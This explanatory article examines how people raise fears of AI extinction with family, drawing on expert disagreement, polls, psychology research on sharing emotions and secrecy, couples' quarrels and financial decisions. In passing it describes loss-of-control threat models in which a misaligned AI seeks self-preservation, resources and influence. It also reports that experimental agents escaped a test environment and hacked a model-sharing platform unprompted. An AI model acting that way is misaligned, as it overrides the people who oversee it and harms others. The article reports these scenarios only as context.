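# Talking with Family about Fears of AI Extinction: Emotional Costs, Strained Relationships and Respectful Conversation

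## What does it mean to bring fears of AI extinction into the family?

Some people believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause the death of all humans, a possibility called AI extinction risk. Some of them tell a husband or wife, a parent, a brother or sometimes a child. For years, mostly researchers, Silicon Valley engineers and the online communities around them discussed this risk, and a family would usually hear about it only if one of its members belonged to those groups, but in September 2026 it became ordinary news.

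Telling family about a fear of AI extinction differs from most family arguments about politics or money. The listener cannot check the claim, because AI experts disagree wildly. If the claim is right, it concerns the listener's own death and the death of everyone else in the room. The speaker also usually wants something from the conversation, though it may not be clear whether that is comfort, agreement, a change of plans about having children, or just not to be alone with the thought. Researchers have hardly studied these conversations, so any account of what harm they do, or whether there is a respectful way to have them, has to rely partly on people's own accounts and partly on research on other fears.

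### Why the experts disagree

The case for worry starts with how companies build AI systems. Engineers train a system on vast amounts of data and reward it for good results rather than writing its aims line by line, and they cannot reliably check which aims it ends up with. A system whose aims differed a little from its makers' intentions would have reasons to keep itself running and to gather money, computing power and influence, since those help with almost any aim. If it were also much more capable than people, they might be unable to stop it. In a thought experiment the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2003 to illustrate the idea, a program assigned to make paperclips sets about turning all matter on Earth, including people, into paperclips, without any malice. The Chicago Sun-Times columnist Steinberg retells it with some mockery in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill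 us?*

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from that September, describes two routes to catastrophe. One is loss of control, and the other is people using a very powerful AI, even one that obeys them, to make biological weapons or wreck infrastructure. Another fear is that AI will start improving AI, with each version helping to build a stronger one faster than humans can follow. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same month, used to lead the company's work on alignment, which means making a system's aims match what people want. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without better alignment methods, and thinks that "most people could die" as a result.

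There are also reasons to doubt these fears. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and considers any number for it a wild guess. Worried people often repeat Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios also cites, judged that the systems of the day could not cause humanity to lose control. It was written before July, when experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human telling them to.

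Some critics distrust all warnings about AI extinction. Hanna and Bender, who host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, spent part of an episode on their disappointment that Senator Bernie Sanders had held an event on the existential threat of AI. Others see the warnings as marketing, since a company that calls its product dangerous implies that it is powerful.

Some people doubt the danger simply because they have had a different experience of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI as a search engine and to tidy emails, with a data scientist at the AI company Anthropic, who watches unreleased models improve all day and talks about them with colleagues at weekends. The manager is baffled by the fuss, while the data scientist thinks the reasons for it are obvious. A married couple with such different experiences could disagree without either of them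 being stupid.

### Possible, likely and inevitable

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as slang and is still partly a joke. Jonathan Liu, who founded a service that swipes through a dating app for its users, told NPR's Kaste that he hoped superintelligence would bring a utopia without work, then almost immediately conceded that it might kill all of humanity, and he was serious about both. People who talk like this every day don't remark on the tone. A parent or spouse hearing it for the first time may well find the light tone more alarming than the estimate itself.

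The numbers are hard to compare because people mean different things by p(doom). Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control that leaves people alive. Hinton's estimate is 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's is around 20%, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A worried son who tells his mother that this means a one-in-four chance that everybody dies has overstated it, probably without noticing.

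People who fear an AI catastrophe may think it is possible, likely or inevitable. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% thinks catastrophe is possible but sees a 90% chance that it won't happen. Someone who thinks it is likely puts the chance above 50%. Doomism, a term familiar from arguments about climate change, is the belief that catastrophe is certain or that it is too late to prevent it. A speaker who thinks catastrophe is only possible can sound to a frightened listener as though they think it is inevitable.

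The listener is only partly to blame for the confusion. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside know the number from other settings, and they wouldn't board an aircraft if the manufacturer's head of safety gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Both "only 10%" and "my God, 10%" are therefore fair reactions.

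"Doomer" is an informal and often hostile name for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. Hanna used it this way when she complained that Sanders was going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space".

AI anxiety is a much wider term, covering any distress about AI, and clinicians have begun to study it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August 2026 half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, and 30% said they were angry, up from 19% in late 2024. Fear for human survival is one form of AI anxiety, but not the most common. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the fear they named most often was job loss (64%), followed by people coming to depend on AI for their thinking (56%). So a sister who answers "I'm worried about AI too" may be thinking of her job.

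### September 2026

In the spring the subject had seemed to be fading. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a March podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), opened by observing that people had moved on and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Some campaigners were trying to reverse this by reaching the general public through sponsored posts and popular video makers (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The effort included an eight-week fellowship whose members had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

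On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and explained why on X. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, and he gave the end of the decade as the date. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that senior people soften their language for the press but admit their fear in private. The post drew so much attention because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, replied in agreement. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' counts of the views on X that week ranged from 110 million to 142 million.

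Hubinger's figure was not new. Hinton and others had been saying much the same for years, but the audience had changed. Many people took the reply as a blunder or as marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. In Congress, members of both parties were alarmed. Senator Ted Cruz, a loud advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Neither Coxon nor Hubinger was preaching doomism. A man who gives up his job to warn the public presumably thinks a warning can still help.

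Three weeks later, CNN's *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described what this was like for parents. It begins with Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, who read the warnings on her phone as she walked home from her children's school. She stopped a block from the door where she had just hugged her four-year-old. Kinder had left the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to found an organisation concerned with AI and jobs. Even so, she said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

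*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* ("Parents Face the Fear of AI"; Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish news article from the same day, tells Kinder's story and several others. Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, thought for a long time about climate change before she decided to have a child, but she did not consider superintelligent computers when her son was born three and a half years ago. Now the fear is constantly on her mind, and she feels that a small group of people is holding everyone hostage. Other mothers ask in online forums what it means to have brought children into such a world. One from North Carolina travelled to Washington to press her representatives to stop AI development. Kinder wants to see a group called "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk".

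These women took their fear to forums, politicians and reporters. Kalaycı's article is good evidence that the fear has entered homes, but it contains almost nothing about what people say about it there. Kalaycı does not describe what any of the women told a husband or a child.

### How many people think extinction likely?

Poll results about AI extinction depend heavily on the question asked. Yahoo and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults in late October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* covered the poll under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day; the reported figure is 53%. Two months earlier, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and only 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear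 war and 34% for climate change. Pandemics and asteroids also ranked above AI.

Answers to questions about "concern" are even harder to interpret. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% said very or somewhat. A person might give that answer because they think extinction is likely, or because they think it is very unlikely but would mind it very much. Kalaycı mentions a newer poll, without naming the pollster, in which 64% said AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence. That statement is easy to agree with, because people can think something could happen without thinking it likely.

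Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the whole sample called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. "Don't care" is a harsh way to describe them. They may feel that nothing they do will matter, or they may have given a pollster an opinion they do not live by. Either way, someone who brings up the fear at home may find that the listener already half agrees and does not want to talk about it. The survey took place three months before Coxon's post, and voters' priorities may have shifted since.

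Views also differ by age. In the August 2025 survey, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group were also more likely to say they understood AI a great deal (34% compared with 5%). The subgroups are small and people are poor judges of their own understanding, but grown children who raise the subject with elderly parents probably differ from them in similar ways.

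### What it might cost, and how anyone could know

People who raise fears of AI extinction with their family may already be distressed themselves. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, told a journalist in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping when he thought about the future, as reported in Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*. Talking may relieve that distress, or may only make someone else distressed too. In a small pilot experiment by Wilson, 79% of participants reported more concern after spending an average of only about three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risk. Other listeners avoid the subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how campaigners should talk about AI risk, gives several reasons, including that people avoid reminders of their own death and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own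 lives. A couple can then start to quarrel, with one partner pressing the subject and the other withdrawing. A child who overhears may become frightened, and is less able than an adult to weigh a 10% chance.

The speaker can also lose credibility. Steinberg mentions two neighbours in his Chicago suburb, one who confided how worried she was and another who is storing freeze-dried food, then jokes about whether AI is going to eat all the food. Relatives can joke about the speaker's fears in the same way, and the speaker still has to live with them afterwards.

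All of these costs are plausible, but the evidence for them is of very uneven quality. First-person accounts and news reports directly describe fears of AI extinction within families, but they are few, and reporters look for people with a story to tell. Polls cover thousands of people individually, but none of those cited above included a question about whether respondents had told anyone at home about their fears. Experiments on AI messages, such as Wilson's, test strangers who read a text and then leave. Advice columns rest on a professional's judgement, and often move on to a different concern. The psychologist who writes for ParentMap acknowledges that talk of existential risk can leave a parent "slightly terrified", then turns to children's use of chatbots in their bedrooms.

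The best-designed research covers children's anxiety, couples who argue, families divided by politics, and fear of nuclear war or climate change, rather than fear of AI. How well it applies to AI depends on the claim. A study of how children pick up fear from their parents' words probably applies to AI about as well as to anything, since a small child cannot tell one invisible danger from another. Studies of climate fear must be applied more carefully. Climate scientists agree on the main facts, so a worried daughter can show a doubtful father what nearly all of them think. AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so if she cites Geoffrey Hinton, who takes it seriously, her father can cite Yann LeCun, who dismisses it.

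## What does holding and voicing the fear cost the speaker?

Psychiatrists have written very little about people who fear that AI will kill everyone. The review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) sorts AI anxiety into five kinds. Most concern work, privacy or what makes humans special, but one is fear for human survival, which the review calls existential or catastrophic anxiety. AI anxiety is not a recognised mental disorder, and the review treats it as a reaction to stress, but it can trigger or worsen anxiety, depression or obsessive symptoms, especially in people already prone to them.

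According to Jo, catastrophic fear persists because the threat is huge and one person can neither predict it nor do much about it. The fear is worse for people who cannot bear uncertainty or who tend to read any uncertain event as the start of a disaster. Warnings from famous experts, news coverage and imagined scenarios can all strengthen it, even in people who have had no bad experience of AI. Some then search for reassurance online, find something more alarming and search again. People doing this in the week of Evan Hubinger's post would have found a lot of alarming material.

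Jo's proposed treatments fit fears about jobs much better than fears about extinction. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient who thinks "AI will completely replace my job" examines the evidence and reaches a milder conclusion, perhaps that AI will take over some tasks while human judgement still counts. A patient who has been avoiding AI starts using it for small tasks, like summarising a document, and finds that it goes better than expected. But someone who fears extinction isn't worried about tasks like these. The review also recommends learning how AI works because, in studies, people who know more about AI are less anxious about it. That may hold on average, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio know as much about AI as almost anyone, and they are very worried.

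Jo wants clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. They can check a fear of flying against the accident rate, but there is no comparable figure for AI extinction, and experts disagree about the risk. Jo's review also suggests teaching patients to see AI as one of many tools that they can understand and manage. A patient who shares Hinton's fear of AI extinction could fairly reply that the therapist has taken a side in a scientific dispute.

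Acceptance and commitment therapy, another treatment in the review, avoids this. The patient would practise noticing "AI will kill everyone" as a thought rather than arguing with it, and would then ask what is worth doing today even while anxious. That makes sense whether the patient's p(doom) is 1% or 50%. So does the practical advice to pick a few reliable sources, stop checking AI news before bed and spend time with people. All of this is professional judgement, though, since Jo acknowledges that few studies have tested any treatment for AI anxiety.

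### A survey with startling figures

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023 with an online form they shared on social media. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, they reported that 96% of respondents had anxiety about death in connection with AI, 92.7% about meaninglessness and 87.7% about guilt.

These figures deserve very little weight. The researchers took a standard questionnaire of thirteen yes-or-no statements, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each. None of the statements is about AI killing anybody. A person who often thinks about death would probably say yes with or without the prefix, and no comparison group answered without it. Almost half of the participants (143) also said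 they were not aware of recent AI such as ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how their answers relate to it. The 96% seems to include everyone who gave an anxious answer to either of two statements about death, though on one of those, 38% said they were not anxious because they were prepared for whatever death might bring.

Another problem is that the study used a convenience sample, meaning whoever happened to see the link and fill in the form, and half of the participants were between 20 and 30. Alkhalifah and colleagues excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis, who might have been the worst affected. Married people scored higher than single people (9.62 compared with 8.45 out of 13), which would matter most for families, but one of the paper's tables gives those scores for different groups.

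People who work on AI risk or follow it closely have also told each other how they feel. One compared the feeling to crossing a very high glass bridge, which is fine until you look down. Another felt low for a couple of months when AI progress was faster than expected. Some cry now and then, or find ordinary decisions difficult because they can no longer picture the life they are planning for. One parent avoids thinking about the risk for long, afraid of breaking down at the idea that a young son may not reach adulthood. Others joke about it. Some are lonely because they live among people who don't think anything unusual is happening.

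### Does telling someone help?

Telling a husband or a sister would presumably relieve some of that loneliness, but it is less clear whether it would relieve the fear. Psychologists use the term "social sharing of emotion" for telling other people about an emotional experience. People do it after 80 to 95% of emotional episodes, nearly always with someone close to them, and most believe that it relieves the emotion.

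Nils and Rimé (2012) tested that belief in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*. They showed 89 people, mostly friends of students and around 20 years old, nine and a half minutes of distressing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each viewer then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling. The researchers had told half of these listeners to be warm and sympathetic and the rest to stay neutral. Within each group, they had also told some to offer a more hopeful way of seeing the film, which psychologists call reframing, and the others to keep their opinions to themselves.

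Sympathy made the viewers feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but it did not calm them. Straight after the talk, viewers with sympathetic listeners rated their upset at 7.01 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.23 for the others. Viewers whose listener had reframed the film were calmer when they watched it again two days later, rating their upset at 5.70, compared with 7.08 for the rest. By then the extra closeness from sympathy had gone. If this holds more widely, a speaker who gets sympathy can feel closer to the listener after the talk but no less afraid.

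Unlike a fear about AI, that film was about things that had already happened and that people had partly put right. Listeners could point out that the footage had helped to close the cattle markets, and that some of the Nazis had stood trial at Nuremberg. Nobody can offer similar reassurance about AI, because nobody knows how it will turn out. Both people in the room also accepted that the camps had been real. A husband who answers his wife's fear of AI with "they'll sort it out" is reframing too, but if she thinks he hasn't taken in the danger, she may well hear it as a dismissal.

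Reframing might still work when it comes from someone who accepts the danger. A friend told the parent with the young son that AI should lengthen the boy's life on average, because the gain could be so large if things go well. The argument is debatable, but the parent found it surprisingly reassuring and didn't have to stop believing that the risk is real.

Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019) reviewed the wider research in *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* and also concluded that simply telling someone about a bad experience tends to revive the feeling. For example, people who chose to express their reactions on the day of the 9/11 attacks had worse emotional and physical health over the next two years than people who chose not to. This is weak evidence, since people who were more shaken may have had more to say. The review also claims that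 reframing makes people lonelier, but Nils and Rimé did not find this.

The review's main concern is co-rumination, in which two people repeatedly go over a problem and dwell on the bad feelings. It brings friends closer but is also associated with symptoms of depression. In one study of women who had told someone about a distressing event, more than half were still talking about it six months later. How much they had talked earlier predicted how much they kept talking, but how far they had recovered barely predicted it. Rimé and colleagues infer that the way the women talked was prolonging their distress.

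That inference is less reliable for AI. People gradually run out of new things to say about an event that is over, but a couple worried about AI get fresh news every week. When they bring it up again, they may be co-ruminating or just keeping up with the news, and it would be hard for an outsider, and perhaps for the couple, to tell which.

Other research suggests that talking can help. *Controlling unwanted memories*, a review of how people manage the emotions that memories bring up, describes experiments in which telling another person about an unpleasant memory weakened its emotional force, an effect that lasted at least a week. The listener had to respond, and telling the story aloud to nobody had no such effect. These experiments dealt with memories, though, so the findings may not apply to a fear of extinction, which is about something that hasn't happened.

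There is better evidence that sharing troubles brings couples closer. *Ease of Mind or Ties That Bind?* (Rauers and Riediger, 2022) gave phones to 100 cohabiting couples in and around Berlin and prompted them six times a day for 15 days. When one partner had told the other about something unpleasant, both felt slightly closer soon afterwards, and sharing predicted greater closeness two and a half years later. Men felt a little better after telling and women felt a little worse after listening, but the study did not show a reliable difference between the sexes. The troubles were everyday ones, and the researchers' examples were oversleeping and thinking about a recent fight. Unlike a fear of AI extinction, these do not require the listener to decide whether to believe in them.

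### Keeping quiet

Staying silent can hurt too, depending on the kind of silence. Slepian (2024), who studies secrecy at Columbia Business School, finds that secrets hurt mainly because people keep thinking about them even when they don't have to hide them. The more often their minds wander to a secret, the worse they feel. Having to conceal it in conversation, which happens less often, adds no detectable harm in these studies.

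*A Process Model of Having and Keeping Secrets* (Slepian, 2022) defines secrecy as the intention to keep information from someone. By that definition, many people who fear AI extinction and say nothing about it are not keeping a secret. A guest at Thanksgiving who holds back a political remark to avoid a debate is not being secretive, because everyone at the table may already know the guest's politics. A daughter who works in AI safety and changes the subject at dinner is in much the same position. But a man does have a secret if he has stopped paying into his pension because he doesn't expect to reach old age, and makes sure his wife doesn't find out.

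The reason for secrecy also seems to matter. McDonald, Salerno and colleagues (2020) studied 1,839 people with various secrets, including how they had voted in the 2016 US presidential election. Dwelling on a secret was associated with regret and feeling inauthentic. Concern for reputation predicted these harms, but concern for relationships did not. So hiding the fear to avoid looking mad may do the speaker more harm than hiding it to spare a grandmother's feelings.

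Confiding in a third party, the usual remedy for a secret, may help less when the secret is a fear of extinction. Confiding typically goes better than people expect, and those who get support and advice dwell on the secret less. Slepian suggests in Scientific American that even a single conversation can lead to a healthier outlook. An affair or a debt weighs on people partly because it is hidden, and telling someone relieves that part, but the prospect of everyone dying is just as bad after the whole family knows. Slepian explains that people keep thinking about secrets because secrets tend to be unresolved, and a fear about AI would be unresolved even if nobody had kept it secret.

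Confiding can also backfire. People cope worse afterwards if the confidant reacts very negatively. This is rare, probably because people choose their confidants carefully, but it may be more common with parents, whom nobody chooses. If the man with the pension tells his wife, he is confessing rather than confiding, because she is the person he has been hiding the secret from. Slepian draws this distinction, and researchers have hardly studied confession.

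### A kind listener who doesn't believe it

None of these studies tested what happens when the listener thinks there is nothing to be afraid of. Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, describes that situation from the speaker's side in *A friction in my dealings with friends*. He thinks there is an urgent risk that a superintelligent AI will take control of the world from humanity.

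The conversation usually starts when a friend asks what he has been up to. He has been working on AI risk, and he refuses to make the situation sound better than he thinks it is. The darker his answer gets, the kinder the friend becomes. This often annoys him, though he knows that is an odd response to kindness. He feels that the friend is trying to help with his state of mind, when he was talking about a danger to everybody. He reacted in much the same way to an invitation to a panel called "AI: opportunities and fears". He agreed to come if the organisers changed "fears" to "risks", which they did.

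He has tried changing the subject. That keeps the conversation pleasant, but he feels he is wasting a chance to talk about something tremendously important. He has also tried ignoring the sympathy and detailing what could be done, which nowadays means politics and legislation. Friends then ask about China, Trump and market forces. He considers these questions fair but extremely hard, so a moderately clever friend who is only playing devil's advocate can win the argument and conclude that the speaker has no plan and is wasting people's time.

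His other approach is to tell the friend that they are talking past each other. He explains that his mood is a trivial symptom of a much bigger problem, and that thinking less about AI might cheer him up but would solve nothing. Sometimes he adds that the problem affects everyone, so the friend has as much reason as he does to look for a solution. At least once, the conversation turned sour. He says he doesn't know how to keep these talks pleasant without missing a chance to convince someone.

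The research on social sharing suggests an explanation. According to Rimé and colleagues, people share emotions for several reasons, including to get comfort, to get advice and to warn others. Listeners are bad at telling what a speaker needs and mostly assume it is comfort. Häggström is giving a warning, but his friends respond as if he had asked for comfort. Sympathy brought people closer in the experiment, but it doesn't do so here, because he takes it as a sign that his friends don't believe him.

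His friends' reaction is understandable too. They asked someone they like a polite question and heard that the world may be about to end. If they don't believe it, they can't honestly act alarmed, and they may not want to argue, so they can offer little besides kindness. Telling them that they face the same danger he does assumes what they doubt. Readers who replied to the post raised this objection, and one compared arguing for AI risk to evangelism.

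In his own comment there, Häggström says that when people who don't believe in the risk go along with it for the sake of discussion, they almost always sound condescending to him, and he suspects that this accounts for most of the friction. But he doesn't think they are particularly to blame. He imagines a deeply religious friend who fears that a sibling will burn in hell for being in a same-sex relationship, and who asks his advice on the assumption that hell is real. He thinks he would find it very difficult not to be condescending himself.

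Hearing these fears can also unsettle the listener. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, the writer calls a man who left his medical degree to research pandemic prevention and AI. The man puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at roughly 10%, and the writer paces the kitchen while he describes one scenario after another. A listener in that position might be worried about AI or about the man himself.

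Häggström writes about friends and acquaintances, who don't usually live with the speaker. Within a family, it would be harder to insist that the speaker's state of mind is a side issue. If a man lies awake every night, that is a problem for his wife whether or not AI is dangerous, and she may be asking about his sleep because it is the part she can help with.

Some speakers find voicing the fear rewarding. Myers, in *Playing Possum with AI*, admits to a "weird glee" in warning friends about AI doom, and to feeling like a heroic Roman sentinel raising the alarm. People may be too embarrassed to confess this, so it is hard to know how common it is. A listener who senses that glee will presumably find it harder to sympathize.

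### A letter home

George Rosenfeld, a deputy director at Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI risk, had the opposite problem to Häggström. He had been saying too little. When he went home to his family around Passover 2026, he found that he could no longer sit with people he loved and have normal conversations without mentioning how drastically he thought their lives might change, so he wrote to them. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, he says of his views that it feels "strange, and lonely, to hold them and not share them" with people he cares about.

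He wants to persuade his readers, and he encourages them to learn more and perhaps contact a politician. But he also tells them that his views are not mainstream, that he was sceptical for a long time, and that humanity will probably avoid the worst outcomes. A relative could disagree with all of it and still understand why he had been preoccupied. Häggström's friends already know what he thinks, so being understood in that way doesn't help him much, and he wants them to change their minds.

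Near the end of the letter, Rosenfeld says that writing it has already helped with the loneliness. The relief may have come from finding the words or from deciding to stop holding back, but it can't have come from a sympathetic reply, because his family had not read the letter yet. The fear had not gone away, and after several years of thinking about AI almost every day he still gets "regular waves of stress, urgency, and sometimes even disbelief". Coefficient Giving published the letter in May because it wants more people to have such conversations, and it would have had less reason to publish a letter that had caused a family argument.

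## Why do talks between adults turn into quarrels, and how lasting is the damage?

An anonymous member of an online forum also tried to explain the danger to a partner, and ended up asking strangers whether to leave her. The poster had grown increasingly alarmed while reading about AI extinction risk, but the partner, who had an advanced technical degree, was not alarmed at all. Hoping to change her mind, the poster sent her essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risk and one of the most pessimistic. She answered that it wasn't a big deal and that they shouldn't worry about it.

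Her reasons were that good AIs would fight off the bad ones, and that anything intelligent enough to cause serious trouble would understand that cooperation leaves everyone better off. The poster thought both arguments shallow. The first does assume that someone knows how to build a good AI, and the second that a very intelligent system would care whether everyone was better off. Even so, the poster could have asked her about them. Instead, the post goes straight on to whether the relationship could survive.

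The poster may have made all of this up. The poster used a throwaway account, and one reader suspected the post was a parody of the forum's members. That reader also advised the poster to accept that the relationship was doomed, because either it or the world would end, and to make the most of it in the meantime.

Other readers took the question seriously, and their answers are useful whether or not the couple existed. One asked why it mattered so much that the poster's partner agree. Did the relationship require agreement on every factual question, or was the poster planning a big change she wouldn't accept? Would it be enough if she fully understood the worry but didn't share it? Another reader thought the poster had confused fears with values, since nothing in the post suggested that she didn't care about humanity's future. A few essays had failed to convince her of a danger the poster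 had spent far longer thinking about. This reader warned against making the relationship depend on her agreement, which seemed uncomfortably like cult behavior.

A third reader pointed out that two people can reach the same conclusion and feel differently about it. Someone might believe in the danger, see no way to affect it and sensibly decide not to think about it much. A fourth described a boyfriend who wanted to help but was carrying on with college because he didn't want to be the whole solution. On this view, a couple can divide the worrying between them.

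### Pressing and withdrawing

The woman may have dismissed a subject her partner cared about so much simply because she found the essays unconvincing. Another possibility is reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 term for the resistance people feel when someone pushes them towards a belief or an action. People like to think they are free to make up their own minds. When someone seems to threaten that freedom, they may defend it by refusing, or by holding the opposite view more firmly than before.

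Essays can feel like pressure when an alarmed partner has chosen them and is waiting for a verdict. Better arguments might help if she found the first ones weak, but they would add to the pressure if she already felt pushed. The poster could not have told which it was from one dismissive answer. If the trouble was reactance, threatening to leave would certainly make things worse, because she could no longer agree without also giving in.

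Couples often then fall into what psychologists call the demand–withdraw pattern. One partner presses for discussion or change, and the other changes the subject, goes quiet or leaves the room. The first takes this as indifference and presses harder, which gives the second more reason to get away. Both come to see their own behaviour as a fair response to the other's selfishness. After enough repetitions, a fairly ordinary difference can turn into two fixed positions, and the couple may start to doubt the relationship itself.

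Fear of AI extinction seems especially likely to produce this kind of quarrel. A wife who thinks everyone may die soon will find it hard to accept "not tonight" for long, and there is always fresh news to bring up. Her husband has no easy way to give her what she wants. He could end an argument about housework by doing the washing-up, but to end this one he would have to share her belief, which he can't do just because she asks.

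The roles can also be reversed. The husband may press his wife to stop reading about AI at night or to see a therapist, and she may be the one who goes quiet. Or he may have no particular opinion about extinction and be sick of the subject. Wired's *Meet the Sad Wives of AI*, a May 2026 essay by Alessandra Ram, is about women worn out by husbands who are obsessed with AI, though these husbands are enthusiasts.

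Researchers have studied demand–withdraw extensively, but not in relation to AI. The communication researcher Paul Schrodt and two colleagues combined 74 studies with 14,255 participants and found an average correlation of 0.36 between the pattern and bad outcomes, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The connection was stronger for the quality of the relationship (0.42) than for the partners' own well-being (0.25). According to TCU Magazine's *Understanding the Silent Treatment*, it made no difference which partner did the pressing. The correlation was 0.38 when wives pressed and 0.39 when husbands did.

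The correlation was 0.41 in studies that included distressed couples and 0.35 in the others, so the magazine exaggerates when it reports that the effect is "much worse" for couples already in distress. These figures also don't show that the pattern causes the harm. The unhappiness could come first, as Schrodt and colleagues acknowledge, because unhappy people have more to complain about and more reason to avoid each other.

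Studies that follow couples over time are more informative about cause. In one, which the psychologist Natalie Rosen described for PsyPost's *This communication pattern is linked to relationship dissatisfaction and sexual distress*, both men and women in couples with more demand–withdraw were less satisfied with their relationship 12 months later. But such studies have disagreed about how far couples' communication predicts what happens to them later. It is reasonable to think that demand–withdraw does moderate lasting harm.

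Applying any of this to the couple on the forum requires inference. The poster describes one demand, in the form of essays, and one response that looks a bit like withdrawal. One reader was willing to bet that the couple had already argued about it and that leftover feelings were distorting both partners' reasoning. That seems likely, but the post doesn't mention an argument.

### Pensions, children and jobs

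The question about big changes was probably the most important one the poster received. A couple can disagree for years about whether there is life on other planets because nothing they do depends on the answer, but a disagreement about AI extinction is different if one partner wants to act on their belief.

Another person who expects an AI catastrophe told their father that they didn't think anyone would survive the next couple of decades, and he took it fairly calmly. When they later told him they weren't saving for retirement, he was horrified. They found the contrast funny. Someone else's father, a software engineer, seemed unbothered to hear that AI might take over the world, but was visibly upset by a passing remark that it might be better than people at his job in five or ten years.

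One explanation is that people constantly hear claims that would change everything if they were true, from get-rich-quick schemes to conspiracy theories. They don't have time to check them all, so they listen politely and don't let the claims affect their feelings or plans until people they know start acting on them. They can treat a forecast of extinction the same way until they learn that the speaker's pension account is empty, which shows that the speaker believes the forecast.

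The first father's reaction also makes sense from his point of view. He presumably thought extinction very unlikely, so he expected his child to grow old with no money. He could treat the forecast as a strange opinion, but the missing savings were a practical problem for someone he loved.

Some people who work on AI risk have stopped saving, including researchers described in The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025). In early 2023, an alignment researcher cheerfully told another writer that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Over the next few weeks, the writer began to wonder about paying in less too. So the habit can spread through conversation, perhaps more easily than the arguments behind it.

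In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues against living as if there were no tomorrow. That can be fun for a day or even a month, he writes, but not for years. He thinks it very likely that advanced AI would wipe out everything of value if somebody built it reasonably soon. But he also thinks that a normal future could still happen, and that people who haven't prepared for one will become more and more anxious as it approaches. He adds that being ready for an ordinary future matters to the people who love you.

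His advice on money follows from this. He would save nearly as much as he would without AI, partly because money could be very useful in a strange future as well as a normal one. Saving also leaves most options open, since someone in the United States who needed the money early could take it out of a retirement account for a 10% penalty plus tax. He advises against running up debts in the hope of never repaying them, except for a mortgage. He wrote this well before the warnings of September 2026, but he had already considered people who expected doom within a decade, and he thought even they would have time to suffer the consequences of reckless decisions.

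A couple can agree about a pension without agreeing about AI. Suppose a wife thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone before they retire, and her husband thinks it is 1%. Her estimate is twenty times his, but it still leaves an 80% chance that they will need the pension, compared with 99% by his estimate. Both are good reasons to keep paying in. The couple could argue for months about the risk of extinction without noticing how close they are on whether they will need the pension.

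This doesn't work for every decision. If she wants to leave a well-paid job to work on AI safety, or to move the family to a city where people do that work, the decision depends a lot on how large the danger is and whether she could help reduce it. He would be giving up income, and perhaps his own job, because of a danger he hardly believes in. Telling him that the work is for his benefit too may not help much.

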